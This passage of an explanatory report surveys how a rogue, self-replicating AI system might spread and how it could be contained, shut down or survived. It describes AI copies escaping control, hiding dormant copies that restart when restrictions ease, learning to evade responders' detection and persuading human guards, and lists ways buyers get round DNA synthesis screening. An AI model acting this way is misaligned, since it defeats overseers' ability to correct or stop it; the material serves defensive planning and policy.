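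Outside experts disagreed about how much this matters. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the post. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought it reasonable to consider the scenario but said nobody yet knows how likely it is. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less novel than it seems. Household devices have spread malicious software before, and the methods that worked against it are a reasonable place to start.

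### How fast could copies spread?

If every copy makes further copies at a steady rate, the number grows exponentially:

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here N₀ is the initial number of copies, t is the elapsed time, and d is the doubling time. With a hypothetical doubling time of 12 hours, one copy becomes 4 after a day and 16,384 after a week. The table compares this with slower growth, starting from one copy each time and ignoring hardware limits.

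| Doubling time | After 1 day | After 1 week | After 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 4 | 16,384 | About 1 million |
| 1 day | 2 | 128 | 1,024 |
| 3 days | 1 | 5 | 10 |

Air and colleagues cite an industry report in which organisations took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. In that time, a system that started on one machine and doubled every 12 hours could spread to about a million machines, while one that doubled every three days would be on about ten. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to double over a period of days, but nobody has measured a doubling time in real conditions. The Qwen trial took just under an hour per copy, but the researchers had prepared every target in advance.

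Hardware limits the number of copies. If the system needs a data-centre chip, can break into only 20,000 suitable machines and doubles its copies every 12 hours, it will run out of machines after about a week. In practice growth would slow earlier, because the system would take over the most vulnerable machines first and more of the machines it tried would already have a copy.

Responders also remove copies. Suppose half of the copies present at any moment are gone after a time h. The formula then becomes

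N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d − t/h)

and the number falls only if h is shorter than d. With a doubling time of 12 hours, removing half the copies every 24 hours would not be enough, and the number would still double daily. Removing half of them every 8 hours would make it halve daily, so 16,384 copies would take two weeks to fall to one. The ratio h/d works like the reproduction number of a disease, the average number of people each patient infects. An outbreak shrinks when the number is below one.

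### What owners of machines and networks can do

Responders can try to lengthen the doubling time or remove copies faster. Most of the people who could do either work for cloud companies, internet providers, power companies and makers of household devices, rather than for AI developers.

Cloud providers have the most control, since they own the machines, know who is paying for them and can close an account within minutes. But an agent that has broken into a customer's account looks like the customer, so the provider may cut off an innocent business. Air and colleagues list signs that could reveal a copy, such as large file transfers and unusual use of AI chips, but legitimate customers who run AI models do the same things every day. In the tests, the agents also set up each copy differently, which makes it harder to write a rule that detects them all. Providers would also have to warn one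 another, or the system could move to whichever one checks its customers least.

Developers already limit outgoing traffic to guard against theft, and such a limit could also slow copying. At ten megabits per second, the largest Qwen model in the tests would take more than a day to send. The limit does nothing if the new copy downloads published weights from a public site, as some agents in the tests did.

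An organisation that has divided its network into segments can also disconnect an infected segment while the rest keeps working. Egypt's government did something similar on a national scale in January 2011, when it ordered internet providers to disconnect and most of the country stayed offline for about five days. Isolation stops copies of the AI system from reaching new machines or receiving help from outside, but copies already inside the segment keep running.

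Shutting off the electricity stops the computers running the AI system, at least until someone restores power. This is reasonable for one data centre, but blacking out a whole region would affect hospitals and water pumps.

Household devices are the hardest case because nobody monitors them. The owner of an infected television box may notice only that it has become slow. Internet providers can disconnect customers whose traffic looks suspicious, and manufacturers can send out security updates, but makers of the cheapest devices often don't.

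Mirai, a program that hijacked several hundred thousand cameras, recorders and routers in 2016, shows how long such a problem can last. It got in mostly by using factory passwords that owners had never changed. Restarting a device erased Mirai, but it could reinfect the device within minutes if the password stayed the same. Three men pleaded guilty to creating it, but by then one of them had published the code and other people were building their own versions.

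Responders had more success with Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008. Researchers worked out which internet addresses the worm would contact for instructions, and companies and domain registries blocked or took over those addresses in advance. The worm's creators largely lost the use of their network, although many computers stayed infected for years. Blocking the addresses worked because Conficker depended on outside instructions, but an AI system that carries its own weights could decide what to do next without contacting anyone.

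### The comparison with quarantine

Quarantine keeps people who may have caught a disease apart from others until they fall ill or are clearly healthy. It helped end the SARS outbreak of 2003 after about 8,000 cases, largely because patients were most infectious after their symptoms began. It worked less well against COVID-19, which people often passed on before they felt ill.

Disconnecting a suspect computer is similar to isolating a patient, and in some ways easier. A computer doesn't suffer in isolation and can stay disconnected for months. Its owner can also erase it and restore it from a clean backup.

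People can leave quarantine after a fixed time because a disease's incubation period has a known limit. A copy of an AI system can lie dormant on a disk for years, so someone has to inspect or erase an isolated machine before reconnecting it. Distance offers no protection either, since a copy can reach another continent as easily as the next room. Unlike a virus, a capable AI system could also learn which signs responders are looking for and avoid them. Quarantine is therefore most promising early, against a system that still needs large and recognisable machines.

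### Three last-resort options

Local measures could fail against a system that has spread around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) of RAND examined three options that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. He assumed that the system was globally distributed, or soon would be, and that it posed an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. These criteria excluded cutting power to data centres and dividing networks, although he thinks such local measures are probably critical to a wider strategy.

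The most destructive option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear explosion in space can induce high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground, which may disrupt or destroy them. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's roughly 150 million square kilometres of land would take about 150 explosions. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100. Larger weapons would hardly reduce the number, because the strength of the pulse levels off as weapons get bigger.

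The option makes sense only if four assumptions hold:

- The pulse would do enough damage to the electronics that the AI system needs.
- The United States would have enough suitable weapons and the means to deliver them.
- The pulse would harm the AI system more than it harmed people's ability to fight back.
- Other nuclear powers would not mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

How much damage a nuclear electromagnetic pulse would do to an AI system's hardware is very uncertain. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the field about tenfold, and large data centres may offer similar protection. An American nuclear test over the Pacific in 1962 knocked out some streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, but that is weak evidence of how modern servers would fare. Vermeer doubts that anyone could learn the real effect without setting off a pulse.

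He considers it extremely unlikely that all four assumptions would hold, especially for a global attack. Targeting a tenth of the land would also be enough only if nearly all the copies were there. Responders would need to know where the copies are to choose the right tenth, and if they knew that, they could cut the power there instead.

The second option, a global internet shutdown, would stop copies from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to attempt it.

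One option is to interfere with routing, the system by which networks tell each other where to send data. The US government would need to control nearly all the largest backbone networks at once and halt their traffic quickly, but most of these networks are probably based abroad. The AI system would also have to be unable to find routes through smaller networks. Vermeer thinks this last assumption may be unrealistic for a very capable system.

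Another option is to disable the domain name system, which translates names, such as those of websites, into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine have headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Having so few operators might make a shutdown easier to coordinate, but the root servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world and other machines store recent answers, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. The names exist for people's convenience, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. The shutdown would then hinder the responders more than the AI system.

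The last option is to cut the internet's physical connections. There are more than 600 active or planned submarine cables and over 1,000 exchange points where networks meet. A few exchanges carry a disproportionate share of the traffic, so disabling them might slow the internet severely. Vermeer believes it is physically impossible to disconnect the internet completely on any useful timescale, because private links and satellites would remain.

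None of these measures would remove any copies of the AI system. People would still have to find and erase them, and organise that work without the internet. Meanwhile, hospitals, banks and power companies would lose connections they rely on.

The third option is to release other AI tools against the rogue system. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue system needs. They would have to break into computers and adapt quickly enough to compete, and ideally people would have a way to stop them afterwards. A hunter/killer AI would find and delete the rogue system's copies. It would have to be skilled enough to defeat an adversary that fights back, and stay under human control.

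Vermeer suspects that those last two requirements may be incompatible, since a tightly controlled hunter could lose to an opponent without such controls. But the hunter could openly use whole data centres, which would give it an advantage over a rogue system that had to find computing power on stolen machines.

Somebody tried a crude version of this idea in August 2003 by releasing Welchia, a worm that removed another worm, Blaster, from Windows computers and tried to install the update that blocked Blaster. Welchia produced so much traffic while looking for computers to repair that it disrupted many of the networks it entered. Although Welchia was far simpler than a hunter/killer AI, its creator had no control over the side effects.

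Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than an internet shutdown or an electromagnetic pulse, but calls them highly speculative. He suggests using AI tools first, then shutting down the internet to stop the remaining copies from spreading, and using a pulse only if everything else has failed. Overall, he judges that existing technical options are unlikely to be reliable against a system that has spread worldwide.

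This judgement covers only what one country could do alone and immediately. It leaves out everything that requires preparation with others, and Vermeer says that planning before a crisis could make further options available. His study does improve on the 2024 assessment by Willis and colleagues in one respect. That assessment left the pathways undefined, but Vermeer assumed one, so he could work out what each measure would require.

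### Is regaining control costly or impossible?

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) offers a way to match measures to incidents. It adopts a definition of loss of control in which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The definition excludes the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, because staff could end them with ordinary commands. If regaining control is extremely costly, people need a plan to contain the system. If it is impossible, people can help only beforehand, by removing the weaknesses that would make it impossible.

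He then separates accidental from adversarial loss of control. In an accidental case, no system is trying to escape, but trading agents, for example, might react to one another so quickly that people can't intervene. The remedy is a circuit breaker, an automatic cut-off like the rules that halt a stock market when prices fall too fast. People can then investigate and restart the systems. In an adversarial case, the AI system works against the response. People need to escalate deliberately and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

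Gruetzemacher sorts the measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt.

| Class | Extent of the disruption | Adversarial case | Accidental case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic kill switches, points where a person must approve |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, networks or robots | Denying the system computing power, dividing or shutting networks | Emergency shutdowns across a country |
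| 2 | Power supply and industrial production | Widespread shutdown despite catastrophic side effects | Joint shutdowns in several countries |

Class 1 is a large step up from Class 0. Gruetzemacher expects that a system that has outgrown one data centre will usually have spread widely, so closing two or three may rarely be enough. Class 2 would probably harm billions of people by interrupting food, water and medical supplies. He would use it only against an imminent threat to human control of the world, confirmed with very high confidence.

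The best opportunity to stop a capable system is soon after it escapes. Gruetzemacher describes a short period when the system still depends on computers that people can identify. The opposite extreme is a swarm of fairly weak agents on cloud servers and consumer devices, where each agent is easy to delete but eliminating all of them is very hard. The replicator that Zhou and Freeman describe would be closer to this extreme. Class 1 measures would work poorly against it because they assume that the system depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach, and no authority has access to all consumer devices, such as television boxes.

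The next step after containment is neutralisation, which means removing the threat before relaxing the containment measures. An adversarial system could leave dormant copies on consumer devices that restart when the networks return. Gruetzemacher would use Vermeer's hunting tools at this stage, because they work too slowly to contain an emergency but could search machines that are already disconnected. The only certain method he offers is to leave some measures in place indefinitely or replace the affected hardware, and he doubts that governments would do either unless the damage had been enormous.

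The main weakness of the scheme is that responders may not know which case they face. A system that spreads through a fault can look like one that is trying to escape, and nobody can tell during the first hours whether control will be difficult or impossible to regain. Responders would have to begin with the measures that do the least damage if they have guessed wrong, such as closing accounts and isolating networks, while they investigate. Anthropic's researchers recommend making devices harder to infect, but also preparing for a world in which nobody can get rid of self-replicating AI systems, according to the Hungarian news site 444's *Az Anthropic szerint hónapokra lehetünk attól, hogy az AI önállóan terjedjen* (2026).

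## What would limit the harm if an AI system could not be stopped in time?

If nobody can stop an AI system in time, people can still protect the things it would use to hurt them. An AI system is software, so to cut off a city's water or start an epidemic, it has to take over pumps or laboratory equipment, or get a person to act for it. Defenders can guard against both without knowing which AI system will attack or whether anyone is giving it orders.

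The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a working model of risk as threat, vulnerability and consequence. Training limits and shutdown plans address the threat. Fixing software and screening DNA orders reduce vulnerability, while backups and food stocks reduce the consequences. Willis and colleagues left the severity cell for AI empty, although many of these measures already existed in 2024.

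### Fixing software flaws before attackers find them

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too easy to misuse for a public release. The aim was for these partners to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a model as good. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier Claude model. In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

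Companies can repair their own products fairly quickly. But much of the internet runs on open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, and which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic has itself scanned this software and publishes a running count of the results (Anthropic, 2026). The table gives the figures for 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
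| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by them | 3,635 |
| Known to have a patch | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. If they fixed 100 a month, which is faster than their average so far, the other 4,458 would take almost four years. The true backlog is probably smaller, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and some of the 3,225 reports sent without outside review may be false alarms. Anthropic also lowered several of its totals in November after discovering that many reports were duplicates (*About this dashboard*, 2026). But there are still too few people to fix the flaws, and by May some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

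The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. He also rejected the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Anthropic has a good reason for some of the secrecy, since details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, and software companies customarily wait 90 days before publishing them. Anthropic now posts a cryptographic hash of each report, which lets outsiders check later that nobody has altered the text. In the meantime, outsiders can't tell from the hash whether a flaw is serious or even real.

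Some outside evidence suggests that defenders are finding more software flaws. The research organisation Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 large software organisations disclosed. The total for June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the Mythos announcement, though part of the rise may come from more people looking.

A patch also protects only the people who install it, and attackers can study it to find the flaw. Microsoft released a patch for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017. The WannaCry worm used the same flaw 59 days later and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, many of which had not updated their computers. An AI system that can turn a new patch into a working attack within hours would leave much less time to install it. Anthropic therefore also advises network operators to use protections that don't depend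 on any single patch arriving in time, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login.

### Running infrastructure without its computers

Some attacks will succeed, so operators need a way to keep working without the systems they have lost. In December 2015 hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. They also damaged equipment that control rooms used to communicate with substations. Staff drove to the substations, closed the circuit breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours.

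This worked because the breakers had manual controls and the companies had people nearby who knew how to use them. A utility that replaces its manual controls with digital ones, or runs remote sites with almost no staff, gives up this option. Keeping the option means paying for equipment and training that will look wasteful in most years.

Organisations also need a fallback for their data. In June 2017 malicious software called NotPetya wiped computers across the shipping company Maersk. The company reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, but first it needed a copy of the directory that controlled who could use its network. The only surviving copy was in Ghana, where a power cut had happened to disconnect the machine. A company can plan for such an attack by keeping isolated backups, which it disconnects from the network after each update and regularly practises restoring.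 Even isolated backups may all be corrupt if the company keeps each one for 30 days and an intruder has been in its network for 60.

Engineers can limit a blackout by dividing the grid into islands that each run on local power. An island has to match supply and demand from the moment it separates. If its plants produce 800 megawatts and its customers use 1,000, it must disconnect 200 megawatts of demand almost at once or it will collapse as well. Many regions also don't generate enough power locally to run alone for long.

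Restarting a dead grid requires power stations that can start without outside electricity, such as some hydroelectric plants. After the accidental blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, operators used such plants along with electricity from France and Morocco. They restored the Portuguese transmission network in about 12 hours and the Spanish one in about 16. An attack on many countries at once might leave no neighbour able to help.

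Operators also need to talk to each other. Shortwave radio can cross continents without cables or satellites, but it is slow and needs trained users. In the United States, FEMA provides generators and fuel to 77 radio stations, which together can reach about 90 percent of the population. An AI system that can imitate an official's voice could broadcast false orders, so emergency teams would need codes they had shared in person beforehand.

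These fallbacks also make it easier to decide on a shutdown. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order drastic containment if they know society can survive it. Suppose a rogue AI would kill a million people unless the government cut the power, and the power cut would itself kill 100,000. If the cut is certain to stop the AI, it saves lives on average only when the chance that the threat is real exceeds 10 percent. If generators and stored water reduced deaths from the power cut to 10,000, that threshold would fall to 1 percent.

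### Screening DNA orders and filtering air

A person who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence, with or without advice from an AI model, usually has to buy the DNA from a specialist company that makes it to order. Many of these companies check who the customer is and compare each order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms. If an order matches, a biologist decides whether the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA.

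An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, says its members account for about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity and screen their orders. That figure overstates the protection, because an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. In 2023 researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the fragments. Turning fragments into a working virus still takes considerable skill, but the suppliers should have questioned the orders.

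A buyer can get around screening in several ways:

- Splitting an order between companies, so that none of them sees enough of the sequence to recognise it.
- Ordering pieces shorter than the length the software checks. Older guidance used 200 genetic letters, and newer guidance uses 50.
- Making short pieces on a benchtop machine, which may not check the sequence at all.
- Using AI to design a protein that works like a known toxin but has a different sequence.

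Researchers led by Microsoft tested the last method on a computer in 2025. They used AI design tools to produce over 70,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins, and existing screening software missed many of them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 percent of the variants most likely to work. Missing 3 percent matters less here than it would for a chatbot's safeguards, because each refused order can lead to an investigation of the buyer. But that deters an attacker only if suppliers record and share refusals.

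Most of this screening is voluntary. The United States issued rules in 2024 that would have required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. In May 2026 Gruetzemacher was unsure whether any recent American proposals on biological risks had enough political support to become policy.

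Protective equipment doesn't depend on recognising a genetic sequence, so a respirator works as well against a virus designed with AI as against a natural one. The main problem is supply. If 10 million essential workers each used one disposable respirator a day for 100 days, the target time for developing a new vaccine, they would need a billion. With reusable rubber respirators, they would need 10 million masks and a much smaller number of replacement filters. US workplace rules also treat a full-face reusable model as five times as protective as a disposable one. Employers would still have to buy the reusable respirators and fit them to each worker before an outbreak. Respirators also do nothing against a pathogen that spreads through food, water or insects.

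### What people should restore first

Restoring a damaged society depends partly on the order in which services are restored, because they rely on each other. Gruetzemacher names governance, digital infrastructure, financial institutions and supply chains as the priorities, but doesn't rank them. The sequence below is a judgement based on what each service needs to run, and the times are rough figures for a rich country.

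| Step | What to restore | Reason for its place | Stopgap until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergency communications and clean control computers | Operators can't coordinate a restart without them | Radio, couriers, printed plans |
| 2 | Power | Almost every other service needs it | Hospital generators, about four days |
| 3 | Water and sewage | Pumps need power, and people need water within days | Storage tanks, about a day |
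| 4 | Fuel, food and medicine deliveries | Filling stations and warehouses need power | Shop stocks, about three days |
| 5 | Payments | Banks need power and working data links | Cash, rationing, cards that work offline |
| 6 | The wider internet and ordinary data services | A hidden copy of the AI system could spread through them | Paper records, local networks |

The real process would be less orderly because some services need each other to start. During a severe freeze in February 2021, Texas utilities cut power to keep the grid from collapsing. Some of the cuts disabled equipment that supplied natural gas to power stations, which then produced even less electricity. Planners can avoid this particular mistake by listing such equipment in advance. Gruetzemacher also worries about gas supplies in cold countries in winter, when a long interruption would be most dangerous.

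If card terminals are down, a shop may have food that its customers can't buy. A terminal can store a transaction and settle it later, and a limit on each purchase keeps the losses from fraud small. Sweden's central bank set July 2026 as its target for making offline card payments possible for essentials such as food, medicine and fuel.

Gruetzemacher thinks food is probably the easiest place to begin because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, though he says no state has acted on their findings. The Department of Homeland Security is responsible for making American society more resilient, but the public can't tell whether its plans would work if the whole country lost critical infrastructure.

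Unlike an earthquake or a flood, a rogue AI might restart after it has been shut down. Gruetzemacher imagines that its dormant copies could come with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system when the authorities relax their restrictions. He recommends restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" and checking them before they return to normal use. These checks would slow every step in the table, so the stopgaps would have to last longer than in an ordinary disaster.

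### Hardening against a takeover

A superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would be a harder test for these defences. Gruetzemacher argues that resisting one would not be hopeless, although many writers on AI risk assume it would be. The argument draws on work by Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater at RAND, who say that defenders don't have to outthink such a system if their protections rest on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can overcome. For example, software can't move a switch that has no connection to any network. The AI system would have to persuade a person to move it, and the attempt can fail or alert somebody.

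Gruetzemacher gives two examples of such protections. Robots could have hardware that stops them from working unless they regularly receive a cryptographic code from a facility under human control. Large power stations could have physical shutdown controls, and two people would have to be present to restart a station.

Requiring several people helps, but how much it helps depends on how many chances the attacker gets. If an AI system has a 30 percent chance of persuading any one guard and must persuade three, its chance at a single site is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent. If it can try 100 such sites, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.973¹⁰⁰, or about 94 percent. The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent, but guards might warn each other after the first attempt, which would improve their chances, or they might have the same training and all fall for the same trick.

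There are good reasons to doubt that hardening would work. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection, probably because people carried it in on USB drives. Replacing the controls of a country's power stations would take years, and a very capable AI system might arrive sooner. It could also invent a weapon that nobody had thought to guard against. Still, unlike alignment and secure data centres, hardening works against a rogue AI, a terrorist with an open-weight model and a hostile government alike. Even partial hardening would help against weaker attackers, who are likely to come first.

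RAND has also published a strategy for surviving the arrival of advanced AI, though it concerns rivalry between states. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to withstand the consequences of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The strategy is modeled on the Cold War, when a country whose nuclear forces could ride out a first strike had less reason to launch early on an uncertain warning. Similarly, a country that expected to survive a rival's lead in AI would feel less pressure to take risks to prevent it. Frelinger and Mueller want to make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces.

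The strategy conflicts with some of the other options. Data centres that can survive an enemy attack are also harder to shut down if the AI system inside them is the problem, unless their owners keep separate controls to do so. The deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues propose also requires each state to remain vulnerable to sabotage, and sabotage would be less effective against a more resilient AI industry.

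### Can anyone plan for an unknown pathway?

Willis and colleagues argued that nobody could usefully review recovery from an AI catastrophe while its pathways and outcomes were so uncertain. The main reply is that many pathways would cause harm through the same few systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) lists mostly familiar dangers that AI makes worse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. A hospital that loses power needs a generator whether the cause was a rogue AI, a criminal or a faulty update.

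The RAND assessment gives this reply some support. For nuclear war, its table recommends stockpiling food and medical supplies and arranging to keep the government running, and for asteroids it recommends making civilisation more resilient. All of these would help after a long failure of power and communications. One of its charts shows AI's effects on existing risks separately from unaligned AGI, but the table marks both "not applicable". Chin has since mapped several pathways in stages to help people design measures for each stage.

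Other RAND researchers have also moved towards planning. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran a series of crisis exercises about a robot insurgency. Participants chose three priorities for work before a crisis: rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy. This work suggests that planning does not have to wait until the pathways are known, though it does not prove that the plans would work.

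An adversary that adapts is a serious problem even if attacks can pass through only a few systems, because it will tend to choose the one with the weakest protection. If a country spends everything on protecting its grid, the attacker may target its water supply instead. Measures that have to recognise an attack are the most vulnerable, because the attacker can test them and change its methods, much as variants of dangerous proteins have evaded DNA screening. A manual switch, a disconnected backup or a respirator doesn't need to recognise anything, so there is less for the attacker to learn. Planners facing an unknown adversary should therefore favour measures of this kind and spread them across several systems. This reduces the harm, but an adversary may still find an unprotected route.

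The harm from gradual disempowerment is even harder to limit. In one version, which Gruetzemacher calls "slow capture", people come to depend on AI across important sectors over the years and lose the skills and institutions they would need to manage without it. No attack or other sudden event would prompt anyone to start a generator or open a recovery plan. Restoring the previous state may not help either, since each step towards dependence could have looked like an improvement.

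A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues offers some evidence of how skills might fade. It covered four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in about 28 percent of examinations. Afterwards, the rate in examinations done without AI was about 22 percent. The study was observational, so something other than AI may have contributed to the drop.

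Regular practice without AI would slow this kind of loss. A grid operator could run a control room by hand one day a month and record how well the staff coped, which would also prepare them for an attack. But practice preserves only the ability to take over. It won't make managers, voters and officials take decisions back if they have come to prefer the AI system's. Willis and colleagues were therefore largely right that emergency recovery doesn't apply to gradual disempowerment, but their reason was too broad. Emergency recovery doesn't apply because gradual disempowerment involves no emergency, whereas a sudden AI-assisted attack on a power grid would be one.

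## Who would respond to an AI emergency, and with what plans and powers?

If an AI-assisted attack suddenly hit a power grid, repair crews and disaster officials would respond regardless of the cause. Someone would also have to recognise that an AI system was involved, order companies to stop their models and warn other governments. Emergency planners usually divide such work into preparation, alert, response and recovery. The Future Society, a policy organisation that works on AI emergencies, notes that California, New York and the European Union have laws on reporting AI incidents, but the US has no federal plan for when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

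### Preparation: plans on paper and plans people have practised

A 2016 presidential directive sets out the roles of American agencies in an ordinary cyberattack. The FBI leads the investigation, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps the victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence. Agencies have practised these roles in national exercises and used them in real attacks. In 2024 CISA ran two tabletop exercises on AI security, in which officials and companies talked through an imagined incident. CISA drew on these exercises for a playbook published in January 2025, which covers voluntary information sharing but gives nobody the power to stop a model.

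The 2022 Act that led to the RAND assessment also requires the Department of Homeland Security to plan for a much larger disaster. The department must add a catastrophic incident annex to the government's operational plans, with a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs, and test that strategy in a national exercise within a year of adding the annex. By December 2026 it did not seem to have published the annex or announced the exercise. Parts of the annex may exist in restricted documents, but state officials and power companies can't rehearse the plan without access to it.

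China has more of the structure in place. Its Emergency Response Law splits the work into four phases. Officials try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, watch for warning signs, respond and rescue people when one happens, and rebuild afterwards. Officials have used this system in natural disasters, severe accidents and public health incidents. The national emergency plan of February 2025 put AI security on a list of areas to monitor, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). In September 2025 a standards committee issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI services. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend that companies automatically monitor a model's inputs and outputs. No AI emergency is publicly known to have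 tested the guidelines.

Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and security faults rather than catastrophes. They want regulators to require frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks and adopt safety policies similar to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This would strengthen the first two of China's four phases. They focus mainly on prevention, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, so their proposal would give an official already facing a rogue AI little beyond an earlier warning.

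RAND published its own recommendations in July 2025. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found that governments and developers had no common way to analyse loss of control. They had not agreed which abilities could lead to it or which warning signs to watch for, and no clear threshold existed at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. The recommendations cover three tasks:

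- **Detection.** Governments and developers should agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for spotting it. Developers should improve their tests, and governments should share more information, including on who has large amounts of computing power.
- **Escalation.** Developers should write down how a warning passes up the organisation, and rehearse it regularly. Governments should consider compulsory reporting, and protect employees who disclose dangers.
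- **Containment.** Developers should prepare measures that are fast and flexible, and support research into better ones, because firewalls and malware detection may not be enough.

Compulsory reporting has advanced the furthest since then, while rehearsal has advanced much less, at least in public. Even after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's published plan included no timed shutdown drill.

### Alert: what companies have to report

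The developer will often have to raise the first alert, because it holds the logs. The rules differ on what it must report and how quickly.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours | January 2027 |
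| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Published July 2025, voluntary |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Published July 2025, voluntary |

A developer that doesn't sign the EU Code has to show by other means that it complies with the binding AI Act. Under the Code, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report incidents.

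Two days is a short deadline by regulatory standards, but it is long enough for an AI system to spread. With a hypothetical doubling time of 12 hours, one copy would become 16 in two days, 64 in three days and 1,024 in five days. The deadlines also start only when a company learns of an incident, which took between nine days and around three months or more in the 2026 cases.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested whether reporting criteria would identify the incidents that need an international response. They drew eight criteria from AI laws and from rules in fields such as health and finance, and applied them to ten incidents. An assessor first asks whether AI was a cause. The assessor then escalates the case at once, even if nobody has been hurt, if a model has helped with a weapon of mass destruction, someone has stolen model weights, or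 a developer has lost control of a system. For other incidents, the assessor considers whether several share a root cause, how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders, whether it can be reversed, and whether a near miss has exposed a wider fault.

The framework escalated five of the ten incidents, produced a milder alert for two and discarded three. It worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as a Chinese-linked spying campaign that used Claude, and less well on harm that builds up gradually. At the peak, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, but no single image would have counted as a severe incident. The framework escalated the case only after the researchers assessed the images as a group. Even that result depended on judgement, because they also report that the case didn't reach the required severity in any single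 category of harm.

Gomez and colleagues trace many of the failures to missing definitions and data. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 of its weekly users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, and Anthropic has measured "disempowerment potential" in conversations with Claude. The two measures only partly overlap, so a regulator can't add them up or set one threshold for both. For harms like these, which have no clear beginning, Gomez and colleagues suggest copying how banks monitor fraud. Banks expect a certain level of losses and raise the alarm when losses exceed it.

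The data gap is more serious for catastrophes. A developer may know that its model helped someone design a weapon but not whether the person built it. The police may find the weapon without knowing about the conversation. Developers therefore hold most of the early evidence but have the least incentive to report it. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, argue that triggers will work only if it is clear what data each party has at each stage of an incident.

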